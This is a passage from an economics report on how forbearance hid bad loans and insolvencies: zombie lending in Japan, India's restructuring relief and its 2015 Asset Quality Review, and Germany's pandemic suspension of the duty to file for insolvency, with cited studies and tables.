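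The test can mistake a healthy firm for a zombie if the firm repays loans during the year, because its interest bill is then small relative to the debt it had at the start. More seriously, the test misses firms that take new loans at normal rates to pay off old ones, a common form of evergreening. Hoshi later found that the test had mislabeled only one of 26 firms with excellent credit ratings but missed many firms on a published list of troubled borrowers. The true share of zombies may therefore have been higher.

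### How zombies harm healthy firms

A zombie builder bids for contracts at prices so low that they would bankrupt it without its bank's help. It also keeps workers whom other firms could use, which holds wages up. Healthy competitors earn less and have less reason to expand, and the lower profits may deter people from starting new building firms.

Caballero and colleagues make this argument with a simple model. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, and each year 500 close and 500 open. (Real turnover is much lower, but the logic is the same.) A recession then reduces every firm's profits by the same amount. The table shows the first year after a moderate shock, with and without bank support for existing firms.

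| | Before the recession | Recession, no support | Recession, banks support existing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that close | 500 | 560 | 500 |
| New firms that open | 500 | 440 | 420 |
| Firms left | 1,000 | 880 | 920 |

The banks save 60 firms, but the crowding keeps out 20 new ones, so the industry ends up with 40 more firms than it otherwise would. In the model, each of the 20 new firms would have been more productive than any of the 60 saved, even after accounting for the cost of setting up. The industry loses fewer firms at first, but its average productivity falls.

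Caballero and colleagues tested whether this happened in Japan by comparing healthy firms in industries with more and fewer zombies. When the zombie share of an industry's assets rose by ten percentage points, healthy firms' annual investment fell by between 0.9 and 2.3 percent of their capital. The lower figure excludes any slowdown that healthy firms shared with zombies. The productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies also widened by about 2 percent, as the model predicts.

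Had the zombie share stayed at its earlier average, a typical healthy wholesaler would have invested an additional 43 percent of its capital between 1993 and 2002, equal to more than three and a half years of normal investment. The cautious estimate is 17 percent, or more than a year's worth. A typical healthy property company's workforce would have grown 3 to 9.5 percentage points more over the decade.

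A collapsing industry can produce zombies and discourage healthy firms from investing, even if the zombies themselves do no harm. Construction, for instance, had both a crash in land prices and a surge in zombies. Caballero and colleagues therefore controlled for anything that affected all firms in an industry in a given year. The effect on investment barely changed. The effect on employment was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant after they also controlled for each firm's sales growth. The evidence that zombies reduced healthy firms' investment is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for an effect on hiring is weaker.

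### What happened to the unemployment rate

Employees of zombie firms still went to work and counted as employed. Caballero and colleagues describe the banks' support as, in effect, a very inefficient employment program, because the government guaranteed the deposits that funded it. In the late 1990s, job losses rose in every sector they examined, but least where zombies had spread most.

Those sectors also created fewer new jobs. Between the early and late 1990s, job creation fell sharply in construction but hardly changed in manufacturing. This shifted some of the burden from people who had jobs to people looking for them. For example, bank lending might save an older builder's job while a school leaver could not find one.

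Unemployment still rose, from about 2 percent in 1992 to more than 5 percent in 2002, so evergreening did not hide the slump. It probably made the increase smaller, at least at first, but nobody could tell by how much from the unemployment rate. Data on hours worked would not have helped much either. Under a job-retention scheme, idle workers show up as a fall in hours, but zombie firms' employees were mostly still working and producing at a loss. This showed up in productivity. In the recoveries of the 1990s, productivity growth in construction, trade and real estate trailed manufacturing by over 3.8 percentage points a year, compared with 1.5 points before 1991.

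### How officials uncovered the losses

For years officials denied that the banks needed much help. In 1997 the Ministry of Finance insisted that they would need no public money, and in February 1999 a senior finance official said that the banking problems would be over within weeks. The government gave the banks public money in 1998 and 1999, but too little to remove their motive for evergreening. Almost half of the money appears to have gone on debt forgiveness for construction companies.

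Banks' loan classifications gave little warning that a borrower would fail. Peek and Rosengren cite a study by the Nikkei newspaper of firms that went bankrupt in 2000. Banks had classed nearly 75 percent of the loans to these firms as sound or merely in need of monitoring.

In late 2001 the FSA began special inspections that focused on large, troubled borrowers. Inspectors reviewed 149 firms and moved 34 of them into the category "in danger of bankruptcy", which raised the required reserves on their loans from 15 to 70 percent. India's central bank later carried out a similar but larger review of banks' loans.

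The FSA still maintained in 2002 that the banks had enough capital, but that changed after Heizo Takenaka became minister for financial services. Under his October 2002 program, banks had to value their loans more strictly, and the major banks had to halve their bad-loan ratio by March 2005. In 2003 the auditors of Resona, one of the largest banks, rejected part of the capital it had claimed, and the government put about ¥2 trillion into the bank. The major banks' bad-loan ratio fell from 8.4 percent in March 2002 to 2.9 percent in March 2005.

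Unemployment also fell after 2003, although many had feared that a clean-up would cause mass layoffs. But exports were growing strongly at the time, so the fall does not prove that a clean-up is painless. Caballero and colleagues suggest that the gains from acting in the late 1990s could have paid for generous support for the workers zombie firms would have had to lay off.

### The small-firm law of 2009

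Japan turned to forbearance again after the global financial crisis. A December 2009 law required banks to try to ease loan terms when small firms or homeowners asked, and banks agreed to more than 90 percent of requests. The Financial Services Agency also narrowed its definition of a bad loan. If a small firm had a credible recovery plan, or seemed likely to produce one within a year, its bank could ease the loan's terms without reporting it as non-performing.

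Banks had to report how many loans they had rewritten under the law, so outsiders could see how many borrowers had asked for help, but not how many could recover. Parliament extended the law twice and let it lapse in March 2013. Bankruptcies fell in each full year that it was in force, but the economy was also recovering from the crisis, so the fall is weak evidence that the law saved firms.

The Irish loans are a better test of whether easier terms prevent default or only postpone it, because Bergant and Kockerols could compare borrowers in the same risk category. A higher credit limit reduced the chance of default for up to a year. Over longer periods no concession reduced it, and borrowers who received one were more likely to default than those who did not. But banks may have given concessions to the borrowers in the worst trouble, which would make forbearance look less effective than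 it was. Banks that granted more forbearance also made fewer new loans to similar borrowers.

Evidence from Spain suggests that lending to zombie firms can reinforce itself. *Estimating Dynamic Spillover Effects Along Multiple Networks in a Linear Panel Model* (Possnig, Rotărescu and Song, 2022) found that, from 2005 to 2012, zombies weakened the banks that lent to them, and that weaker banks then supported more zombies.

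### Did zombies cause the stagnation?

In *Why Did "Zombie" Firms Recover in Japan?*, Fukuda and Nakamura (2010) found that few of Japan's zombie firms went bankrupt and that a majority had recovered substantially by the mid-2000s. If the government had forced them all to close in 1998, it would have destroyed many firms that later did well.

*What happened to "Zombie" Firms in Japan?* (Nakamura and Fukuda, 2012) reports that cutting staff and selling buildings and other fixed assets helped zombies recover, while sales growth did not, especially in the 2000s. Many of these firms began to recover only when they made the cuts they had put off, so many of the layoffs that evergreening had prevented came anyway, several years later. Fukuda and Nakamura also found that restructuring did little good at firms with opaque accounts, or without outside financial support and a growing economy.

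Weak demand and falling prices also held Japan back. If zombies had been the main cause of the stagnation, growth should have picked up strongly once the banks dealt with their bad loans. Nakamura and Fukuda point out that growth remained weak and deflation continued even though the bad-loan ratio had fallen sharply. Zombies probably made a long slump worse, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it.

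The number of zombies also depends on the definition. Under Caballero and colleagues' main test, zombies held 15 percent of Japanese firms' assets in 2002. The share is 9 percent if a firm must fail the test three years in a row, and 28 percent under their loosest definition. Estimates for other countries vary just as much. *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Incerti and colleagues, 2023) classified 1.5 to 2.5 percent of Italian manufacturers as zombies, counting only firms that a statistical model gave a high risk of failure for at least three years. Studies based on interest payments have put the share as high as 10 percent in some economies. A government using the zombie share as a warning would have to choose a definition in advance and keep to it.

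Evergreening on the Japanese scale is not inevitable. *Zombie-Lending in the United States* (Göbel and Tavares, 2021) found few zombies among listed American companies, and it cites work by Favara and colleagues that found the same among private ones. American banks tended to lend less to firms that were becoming zombies. But the paper also found that healthy small and medium-sized firms grew more slowly where zombies did receive credit.

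Evergreening can make default figures misleading even about healthy firms. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues cite a study of Italy after 2008 in which lending to zombie firms reduced defaults among firms with no future and raised them among otherwise sound firms. Total defaults alone would not have shown either change.

### Ten years from recognition to clean-up

Banks and officials had recognized the bad-loan problem by 1992. Investors suspected that it was worse than the accounts showed, and in the 1990s other banks charged Japanese banks extra to borrow. But official figures began to show which large borrowers were in danger only in April 2002, when the FSA reported on its special inspections. The government adopted its clean-up program six months later, in October 2002.

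## India, 2008–2018: an audit uncovers bad loans

In 2015 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and bank regulator, examined most of Indian banks' lending to large borrowers, going much further than Japan's inspectors had. Because this review came a few months after the Reserve Bank ended seven years of forbearance, India has unusually good figures on how many bad loans forbearance can hide.

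### A restructured loan could still count as sound

Until August 2008, an Indian bank that restructured a loan (eased its terms for a borrower in difficulty) generally had to move it from "standard", meaning sound, to "sub-standard", the mildest class of bad loan. That month, because of the global financial crisis, the Reserve Bank began letting banks keep a restructured loan in the standard class if the borrower's trouble was temporary. Chari, Jain and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Unholy Trinity*, point out that the Reserve Bank gave no criteria for telling temporary trouble from insolvency, so each bank decided for itself.

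Suppose a steelmaker owed its bank ₹1 billion and could not pay. At the rates in force in 2008, the bank needed a reserve of ₹100 million once it classed the loan as sub-standard. This rose to ₹200 million after a year, ₹300 million after two years and the full ₹1 billion after four. If the bank instead restructured the loan and kept it in the standard class, it needed a reserve of ₹2.5 million to ₹10 million, depending on the borrower's industry.

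At first the relief worked as intended. *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of the Government of India's Economic Survey for 2020–21, describes research by Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri that compared how different banks treated the same firm in the same year. Banks with more customers hurt by the crisis had more to gain from the relaxed rule. Between 2009 and 2011, these banks were no more willing than others to restructure a given firm's debts. Between 2012 and 2015, they restructured about ₹35 million more per firm than other banks did, which suggests they had become less careful about which borrowers they helped.

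### Why the relief outlived the crisis

Economic growth recovered from 3.1 percent in the financial year ending March 2009 to 8.5 percent within two years. The Government of India argues that the Reserve Bank should therefore have withdrawn the relief in 2011. The Reserve Bank announced the withdrawal only in May 2013, and it took effect in April 2015.

Raghuram Rajan, the governor who oversaw the audit, gave a different account of the recovery in *Issues in Banking Today* (Rajan, 2016). He said the Reserve Bank had expected the borrowers' problems to pass, but growth had not returned to their industries. Many of the loans had paid for roads, power plants and steelworks during a lending boom before the crisis. One of Rajan's deputies described projects that stalled because they lacked environmental clearance or a fuel supply, in the speech *Asset Quality Challenges in India* (Mundra, 2016).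 National growth figures were a poor guide to whether these firms could repay their loans.

State ownership of banks probably mattered too. Government-owned banks held about 70 percent of the banking system's assets, and if they admitted their losses, the government would have to give them more capital. Chari and colleagues argue that this put the Reserve Bank under pressure to wait. In May 2014 a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank estimated that state-owned banks' core capital would fall by ₹2.78 trillion if the relief ended at once and the banks set aside a prudent 70 percent against restructured loans.

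While the relief lasted, banks could report higher profits and pay higher dividends, much of which went to the government. In 2012–13, the share of profits paid as dividends was about nine percentage points higher at banks with many restructured loans than at banks with few. Bank managers also had a personal reason to avoid reporting losses until they retired, since a good record could lead to seats on company boards.

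State-owned banks used the relief most. Restructured loans rose from 0.8 to 8.5 percent of their lending between March 2008 and March 2015, and from 0.6 to 2.9 percent at private banks.

### Who received credit

Indian law forbids banks to name their borrowers but lets firms name their banks, so Chari and colleagues used firms' annual reports to match 8,331 firms with their main banks between 2006 and 2016. They classed a firm as a zombie if it borrowed at less than the prime rate of State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, and its debts exceeded 15 percent of its assets. They compared how zombies' debts changed at state-owned and private banks once forbearance began, using healthy firms to account for other differences between the two kinds of bank.

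After 2008, borrowing by zombies whose main bank was state-owned grew by about 6 percent, while borrowing by zombies with a private main bank fell by about 21 percent. Solvent firms that were short of cash, which the relief was meant to help, also received more credit, but so did firms with too much debt. The pattern did not reverse after the Reserve Bank announced the end of the relief.

A ten-percentage-point increase in the zombie share of a bank's customers was associated with an 11 percent fall in lending to healthy firms relative to zombies. Zombie customers of state-owned banks didn't invest noticeably more during the main period of forbearance, but they spent a larger share of their budgets on wages. Some of the credit may therefore have protected jobs or pay.

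The figures are imprecise because the data show a firm's total debt, not what it owes its main bank, and because the definition of a zombie is so broad that it covers at least 42 percent of the firms at three-quarters of the banks. But a stricter test also suggests that credit quality worsened. The Government of India found that the share of new loans going to firms whose profits did not cover their interest rose from 5 percent in 2007–08 to 27 percent in 2014–15. Because more firms were in trouble by then, it also looked at the weakest quarter of firms each year. Their share of new loans still rose from 20 to 43 percent.

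### How the audit worked

The Reserve Bank's examiners checked a small sample of each bank's loans in a routine annual inspection, according to an explainer in The Hindu. The Asset Quality Review of 2015 was much larger and relied on a new database of loans above ₹50 million, which showed what each large borrower owed to every bank.

The review covered 36 banks, including all the state-owned ones. Together, the 36 banks made 93 percent of bank loans. The Reserve Bank of India's *Financial Sector Regulation* says that the sample contained only 5 percent of the accounts in the database but more than 80 percent of the money lent. Reviewers could therefore find most of the losses by checking a fairly small number of files.

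From July to September 2015, examiners compared how different banks had classified the same borrower and checked each loan against the Reserve Bank of India's rules. They recorded a "divergence" wherever a bank had classified a bad loan as sound or set aside too little to cover losses on it. The Reserve Bank's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2016) describes these divergences as significant. The Reserve Bank told the banks to correct their books, and the first corrections appeared in their results for the last quarter of 2015.

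Banks had until March 2017 to finish reclassifying loans and build up the missing reserves. Rajan explained that the Reserve Bank spread the work over six quarters because lenders could still rescue some projects by acting together. Banks also tended to stop lending to a project once they had classed one of its loans as bad, even if the project was viable. The Reserve Bank did not publish its own estimate of the final losses, so outsiders had to infer the effect from the totals.

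### Hidden loans and loans that went bad later

Bad loans rose from 4.3 percent of all bank lending in March 2015 to 7.5 percent a year later and 11.2 percent in March 2018. Forbearance had hidden only part of this 6.9 percentage point increase, because some loans went bad after the audit.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Financial Institutions* (2016) lets us separate the two for the first six months. It reports bad loans alongside restructured loans that banks still classed as sound. If a bank relabels a restructured loan as bad, bad loans rise, restructured loans fall and the total stays the same.

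| Percent of all lending | September 2015 | March 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 5.1 | 7.6 | +2.5 |
| Restructured loans classed as sound | 6.2 | 3.9 | −2.3 |
| Total | 11.3 | 11.5 | +0.2 |

Relabeling thus accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the increase in bad loans over those six months. This estimate is approximate because some restructured loans may have recovered while other loans failed. But the Reserve Bank also attributed most of the rise to reclassification, and its figures for the largest borrowers support this. In September 2015, the 100 largest borrowers owed about 16 percent of all bank loans but only 3 percent of bad loans. By March 2016, their share of bad loans had risen to 19 percent.

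Relabeling explains less of the rise in bad loans over the next six months. Bad loans rose from a revised 7.8 percent in March 2016 to 9.1 percent in September, according to a summary of the Reserve Bank's following report reposted by TaxGuru. The total of bad and restructured loans rose by 0.8 points, from 11.5 to 12.3 percent, so relabeling restructured loans as bad can explain only 0.5 points of the 1.3-point rise in bad loans. The rest came from loans that had recently gone bad or that banks had hidden without restructuring them.

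The figures for restructured loans were public all along. In March 2015 these loans made up 6.9 percent of lending, and another 4.3 percent was reported as bad. Together they came to 11.2 percent, the same as the bad-loan ratio three years later. The exact match is partly luck, but the sum was a much better warning than the reported bad-loan ratio alone. An even broader measure used by Mundra, which also included loans the banks had written off, rose from 9.8 percent in March 2012 to 14.5 percent in December 2015.

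Outsiders could not tell how many restructured borrowers would recover, and past experience would have misled them because banks were now applying the label "restructured" to a much weaker group of borrowers. According to the Government of India, firms restructured before 2008 became about 50 percent better able to cover their interest from profits over the following two years. Among firms restructured under forbearance, that ability fell by 27 percent.

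### What the audit missed

Indian banks could also evergreen bad loans, as Japanese banks had. They had to disclose a restructuring, but not a new loan that kept an old one current. A bank could also lend to a healthy company in the same business group, which could pass the money to the struggling borrower.

The Government of India describes one such group without naming it. Banks stopped lending to the group's most troubled company after 2012. Over the next three years they lent about ₹22 billion to a profitable sister company, although the group earned too little to pay any of its interest. The sister company's loans looked sound on the banks' books. It is not known whether the sister company passed the money on.

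The audit appears to have found little of this lending. Banks that had lent heavily to weak firms or firms related to them did not have noticeably larger divergences than other banks. At Yes Bank, a private bank, the Reserve Bank's findings totaled about 5 percent of loans, while the government's two indicators of disguised lending were 38 and 52 percent. The bank reported less than 1 percent of its loans as bad in March 2016 and almost 17 percent in March 2020, when the Reserve Bank had to rescue it.

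Some of those loans may have been sound in 2015, so Yes Bank's collapse does not show how much the audit missed. But the amount banks added to their reserves doubled in 2017–18, the year after the clean-up was supposed to be complete, so the amount hidden in 2015 was probably larger than the sum of bad and restructured loans.

### Did the audit cut lending and growth?

*Bank Cleanups, Capitalization, and Lending* (Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri, 2021) argues that the audit harmed the economy because the government did not give banks enough capital to cover the exposed losses. Investors did not supply the missing capital, even though the banks' accounts were now more accurate. Banks short of capital then lent less to good borrowers and favored weak ones, as in Japan.

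Chopra and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year from banks that the audit had affected to different degrees, to rule out that lending fell because firms wanted to borrow less. A bank with one standard deviation more exposure to the audit cut its lending by up to 4 percent. Firms could not fully replace the credit elsewhere, and more of their investment projects stalled.

The government had underestimated how much capital state-owned banks needed. It put ₹250 billion into them in the first year and planned another ₹450 billion over the next three. By March 2019 it had provided ₹2.5 trillion, while the banks had reported ₹5.65 trillion in additional bad loans. BloombergQuint's *Delayed Bank Recap Key To India's Pre-Covid Slowdown, Shows New Research* explains that officials had spread out the payments because they expected the banks to raise some of the money from investors.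 Rajan had said in February 2016 that the support already promised would be enough.

Responding to those who blamed the clean-up for weak lending, Rajan (2016) argued in *Resolving Stress in the Banking System* that the cause was bad loans at state-owned banks, which only a clean-up could fix. During 2015, most of which came before banks began correcting their books, lending other than food credit grew by 6.6 percent at state-owned banks and 20.2 percent at private ones. This gap suggests that hidden losses were already holding back credit, but it does not show that the audit was harmless. The two explanations are compatible, because bad loans slowed lending before 2016 and admitting them without replacing the lost capital slowed it further.

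The Government of India agrees with Chopra and colleagues about the damage, but this is not independent support, because its chapter draws heavily on their research and Subramanian was the government's chief economic adviser. The chapter still recommends an audit as soon as forbearance ends, together with compulsory new capital for the banks, rather than concluding that India should have skipped the audit. It compares forbearance to an emergency medicine that India kept taking as a "staple diet".

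Its evidence that this delay slowed growth across the whole economy is weaker. Large economies whose bad-loan ratios peaked in 2009 or 2010 later grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than before the crisis, while those whose ratios peaked after 2014 grew 1.7 points more slowly. But the second group includes Italy, Portugal and Russia, which had many other problems. It also includes India, where growth fell by only 0.3 points.

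### The insolvency code and the three dates

India's courts were slow to recover money from firms that defaulted, which gave banks another reason to postpone. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, enacted in May 2016, brought the insolvency of companies, partnerships and individuals under a single law. Rajan hoped it would let creditors collect what they were owed within a reasonable time.

According to *Unearthing Zombies*, a study of confidential regulatory data, the code had little effect on whether banks admitted bad loans, especially at banks short of capital. On 12 February 2018 the Reserve Bank set time limits for dealing with troubled loans and removed lenders' discretion over which loans to class as delinquent. Chari and colleagues date the complete end of forbearance to that month.

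Mundra says signs of stress were becoming evident by 2012, so insiders could see the trouble before the headline bad-loan ratio began to reflect it in the results for the last quarter of 2015. The insolvency code became law in May 2016, about four years after the first signs. The Reserve Bank had ended the main relief in April 2015, before the headline ratio jumped, so the policy change produced the higher figures rather than responding to them.

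## Germany, 2020–2021: the duty to file for insolvency suspended

In the American, Japanese and Indian cases, regulators let banks put off admitting losses. In March 2020 Germany instead excused insolvent firms from filing for insolvency. Company insolvencies then fell for two years, although the pandemic had caused a deep recession. Economists had to estimate how many more would normally have occurred.

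### When a German director must file

The director of a German limited company must file for insolvency if the company is illiquid or over-indebted, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2021) explains. A company is illiquid if it cannot pay its debts on time, and over-indebted if it owes more than it owns and is unlikely to survive the coming year. The director has at most three weeks to file or, since 2021, six weeks if the company is over-indebted. A director who waits longer may have to compensate creditors and can face prosecution. The rule protects suppliers, who might otherwise keep delivering to a firm that cannot pay them. Sole traders have no such duty because they are personally liable for their debts.

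A law of 27 March 2020 suspended the duty to file for insolvency, retroactively from 1 March. *Wiedereinführung der Insolvenzantragspflicht*, a Bundestag paper by opposition members, describes how the exemption changed.

| Period | Who did not have to file |
|---|---|
| 1 March to 30 September 2020 | Firms that the pandemic had made illiquid or over-indebted |
| 1 October to 31 December 2020 | Firms that the pandemic had made over-indebted but that could still pay their bills |
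| 1 January to 30 April 2021 | Illiquid or over-indebted firms that had applied for pandemic aid |

The last stage of the suspension was originally due to end on 31 January 2021 but was extended to the end of April. Janjuah and Knof (2021), in *Die Insolvenzantragspflicht bleibt bis Ende April ausgesetzt*, warned clients not to rely on headlines about the extension, because it did not cover every firm. For a firm to be covered, the aid also had to offer some prospect of making it solvent again.

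In practice, the exemption probably covered more firms than the law intended. Dörr, Licht and Murmann (2021), in *Small firms and the COVID-19 insolvency gap*, point out that small firms publish so little about their finances that officials could hardly check whether the pandemic had caused their insolvency. Some firms that were failing anyway could therefore also use the exemption.

### Insolvencies fell in a recession

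Company insolvencies in Germany fell by 15.5 percent in 2020, even though the economy shrank by about 4 percent. In the recession of 2009, they had risen by 11.6 percent to 32,687. The annual figures up to 2024 come from the federal statistical office, Destatis. The 2025 total comes from osna.fm's *German Courts Register Ten‑Year High in Corporate Insolvencies, Up 10.3% in 2025*, and the latest figure from Knauth (2026), *Amtsgerichte entscheiden*.

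| Period | Company insolvencies | Change on a year earlier (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18,749 | −2.9 |
| 2020 | 15,841 | −15.5 |
| 2021 | 13,993 | −11.7 |
| 2022 | 14,590 | +4.3 |
| 2023 | 17,814 | +22.1 |
| 2024 | 21,812 | +22.4 |
| 2025 | 24,064 | +10.3 |
| January–August 2026 | 17,252 | +6.6 |

Some of the fall in 2020 would have happened anyway. Insolvencies had declined every year since 2009, and *Number of business insolvencies down 2.9% in 2019 year on year* (Destatis, 2020) reported that the 2019 total was the lowest since the current insolvency law took effect in 1999. But the earlier declines were 2 to 8 percent a year, in a growing economy.

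The insolvency figures also lag filings, often by about three months, because Destatis counts a filing only after the court's first decision (*Unternehmensinsolvenzen im Juli 2026*, 2026).

Large failures still showed up in the statistics in 2020. Insolvent firms employed 187,895 people that year, up from 143,666 in 2019, according to a long-run series in the Statistische Bibliothek, the German statistical offices' online archive. Creditors' claims rose from €26.8 billion to €44.1 billion. Anyone tracking jobs at insolvent firms would have seen the situation getting worse, even though the number of insolvencies fell. In 2021, the jobs figure dropped to 75,687 and no longer gave that warning.

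### How to estimate the insolvency gap

The insolvency gap is the number of insolvency filings expected from firms' finances minus the number recorded. To estimate it, Dörr and colleagues used credit scores from Creditreform, Germany's leading credit agency, which rates firms from 100 to 500, with higher scores for weaker firms. Their data covered 2.4 million score updates for 1.5 million firms.

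They took every firm whose score Creditreform updated between April and July 2020 and checked whether it filed for insolvency within four months. They then looked for similar firms among updates from before the pandemic, between July 2017 and December 2019. A match had to be in the same sector (of 13) and size class (of four), and its score had to have changed by a similar amount. From these candidates they picked the firms closest in age, recent credit history and size of the latest change, weighting each difference by how much firms usually vary on that measure.

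In the study's own illustration, a small catering firm did not file in 2020, but two of its five closest matches from before the pandemic had. This suggests that the firm would normally have had about a 40 percent chance of filing. Averaging over all the matches in a sector and size class gives the expected insolvency rate, and the gap is then:

insolvency gap = expected insolvency rate − actual insolvency rate

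Among hotels and restaurants with up to 10 employees, the actual insolvency rate was 1.11 percent, which was 1.15 percentage points below the expected rate of 2.26 percent. Out of every 1,000 such firms, about 11 filed, 12 fewer than the expected 23.

### Which firms were missing

Almost all the missing firms were very small. The gap averaged 0.80 percentage points among firms with up to 10 employees and 0.03 points among those with 11 to 49. It was close to zero among medium-sized firms, and large firms fail too rarely to show a pattern.

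Dörr and colleagues multiplied these rates by the number of active firms in each size class to estimate the number of missing insolvencies. Germany had about 3.11 million firms in the smallest class, and 0.80 percent of them is roughly 24,900. Adding 90 firms for the next class and subtracting 19 for the medium-sized class gives a total of about 25,000.

The missing firms also tended to have been weak before the pandemic. The table shows the gap between expected and actual filings in seven sectors, for firms with up to 10 employees. A negative number means that more firms filed than expected. "Weak" firms are those whose average credit score over three years was worse than the median.

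| Sector | Gap, all firms (percentage points) | Weak firms | Strong firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.15 | 1.71 | −0.29 |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.07 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| Manufacturing and construction | 1.03 | 1.84 | −0.01 |
| Transport and logistics | 0.70 | 1.28 | −0.08 |
| Business services | 0.70 | 1.22 | −0.02 |
| Health and social services | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Arts and entertainment | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.25 |

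The gap varied even among the sectors the pandemic hurt most. In a survey of 2,344 firms that accompanied the study, hotels, restaurants and entertainment businesses reported by far the worst effects. Hotels and restaurants had the largest gap, but the gap in entertainment was too small to be statistically significant. In both sectors, firms with good credit scores failed more often than such firms' pre-pandemic record would suggest, despite the support.

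The total of 25,000 is less reliable than the finding that the missing firms were small. Before the pandemic, 0.71 percent of score updates were followed by an insolvency within four months. Applying that rate to all 3.47 million active firms, as the study did with its estimated gap, gives about 24,600 insolvencies in four months, nearly a third more than Germany recorded in all of 2019. This is probably because Creditreform updates the scores of troubled firms more often, so firms with a recent update are riskier than average. Adding the estimated gap to the 16,300 insolvencies that Dörr and colleagues counted for 2020 also gives a total about a quarter higher than in 2009.

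The method can also miss firms that government support saved. Strong firms rarely failed before 2020, so their expected insolvency rate is close to zero, and the gap between expected and actual insolvencies cannot exceed the expected rate. A healthy restaurant that would have closed without aid therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate. This partly explains why the missing firms look so weak.

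### The filing suspension or the cash?

The government also offered firms with up to 10 employees grants of €9,000 to €15,000 for three months. Small and medium-sized firms with more than 10 employees could borrow up to a quarter of their 2019 revenue, with a full state guarantee and no credit check. Firms could also postpone taxes, and the state paid part of the wages of idle workers. Because the grants, the loans and the suspension began at about the same time, Dörr and colleagues could not measure their effects separately.

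They argue that the suspension and the money worked only together. Suppose a hotel company owns €300,000 and owes €250,000, then borrows €100,000 to pay rent and wages during a lockdown. Once it has spent the money, it owes €350,000, and under the normal rule its director might have to file. Directors would have avoided loans that could put them in that position. But without the money, the hotel would have run out of cash even with the duty to file suspended.

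The aid money seems to have mattered more than the suspension. Illiquid firms generally had to file again from October 2020, and the last exemption ended in April 2021. Yet insolvencies fell in 2021 and rose by only 4 percent in 2022. They should have jumped in 2021 if the suspension had been the main thing keeping firms out of court. The credit insurer Coface dates the rise to the middle of 2022, when the aid programmes expired. *Corporate Insolvencies in Times of COVID-19* (Dörr, Licht and Murmann, 2021) reports that filings had increased somewhat in the third quarter of 2020, while the full suspension was still in force.

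American evidence supports this too. Dörr and colleagues cite a study that found a sharp drop in bankruptcy filings by small US firms in 2020, even though US law has no general duty to file. But they also note that insolvencies fell most in countries that had changed their insolvency rules. German law also did not return fully to normal in May 2021. Until the end of that year, a firm that the pandemic had made over-indebted needed to show only that it would probably survive for four months, instead of the usual twelve. The suspension probably reduced filings most in the spring of 2020, and the money kept them low afterwards.

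### Did the missing insolvencies come back?

Germany had about 12,800 fewer insolvencies from 2020 to 2023 than it would have had at the 2019 rate. From January 2024 to August 2026, it had about 13,100 more than at that rate. This excess has made up for the earlier shortfall, but not for the much larger gap that Dörr and colleagues estimated.

The firms that failed later were not necessarily the ones that aid had kept alive. A weak shop that survived on grants in 2020 should have got into trouble soon after the aid ended, so a backlog of delayed failures could explain much of the increase in late 2022 and 2023. It is a less convincing explanation for the rise in 2025, three years after the aid expired.

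The Halle Institute for Economic Research, IWH (2026), counted 17,604 insolvencies of partnerships and corporations in 2025, the most since 2005. They affected about 170,000 jobs, 62,000 of them in manufacturing. These firms also differed from those missing from the 2020 insolvency count, which had been mostly tiny and spread across services, trade and industry.

Firms also had new problems. The European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from below zero to 4 percent between July 2022 and September 2023, which made it more expensive to renew loans. When insolvencies rose by 22.9 percent in October 2024, the German chambers of commerce, DIHK, blamed falling demand at home and abroad, the cost of energy and skilled workers, taxes and bureaucracy, according to Reuters. In DIHK's *Another Record Amid Gloomy Prospects* (2026), its chief analyst again called for relief on taxes, energy prices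 and bureaucracy. DIHK lobbies for its members, so the causes it names are also problems it wants the government to fix. But demand was in fact weak and energy was expensive, and the suspension caused neither.

Many of the missing firms may never appear in the insolvency figures. Some recovered, and others may have closed without going to court, as most German businesses do when they shut down. IfM Bonn's *Increase in insolvencies in the first half of 2025* (2025) counted 142,000 business closures in those six months and only 12,000 insolvencies. To find out how much of the later rise was a backlog, researchers would have to follow the individual firms that Dörr and colleagues expected to fail.

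Company insolvencies rebounded much sooner in Britain than in Germany, where they did not pass their 2019 level until 2024. In England and Wales, they fell from about 17,000 in 2019 to fewer than 13,000 in 2020, then reached about 22,000 in 2022. Britain had also restricted creditors' power to force companies into liquidation, and it lifted the last of these restrictions in March 2022. The quick rebound fits the idea of a backlog better than the German figures do, but British firms also faced rising energy prices and interest rates that year.

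### Were the firms worth saving?

Dörr and colleagues worried that indiscriminate aid had preserved weak firms that would crowd out new ones, as happened in Japan. They did not call these firms zombies, because they had followed the firms for only a few months. They also classed every firm with a score worse than the median as weak, though many such firms would have survived a normal year.

Gourinchas and colleagues make the best case for the support in *Estimating SME Failures in Real Time*, which models small and medium-sized firms in 11 European countries. They estimate that without government support, the pandemic would have raised the failure rate by 6 percentage points and put 3.1 percent of jobs at risk. The firms that would have failed were about as productive as other firms and growing about as fast. If so, letting them fail would have done little to move workers and capital to better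 businesses. It would mainly have closed firms that depended on serving customers in person or had little cash in reserve.

Gourinchas and colleagues ask which firms would have failed in a lockdown without aid, while Dörr and colleagues ask which would have failed if credit scores had predicted insolvency as they did before the pandemic. The two studies are compatible, because support could have saved many sound firms from the lockdown and some weak ones already close to failure. The absence of a wave of insolvencies in 2021 and 2022 suggests that most of the firms were not hopeless, although continuing aid also kept the numbers down.

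This defence depends on the loss of income being temporary, as it was for most firms once restaurants and shops reopened.

### The duty returned before the figures recovered

When the government suspended the duty to file on 27 March 2020, it expected a wave of insolvencies, but nobody knew how many firms would fail. *The COVID-19 Insolvency Gap* (Dörr, Murmann and Licht, 2021) provided the first public estimate of the gap between expected and actual insolvencies in February 2021. The official count stayed below its 2019 level until 2024. The duty to file returned in full after 30 April 2021, but the government had set that end date in January, before the estimate came out.

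## US mortgages and student loans, 2020–2026: household payments paused

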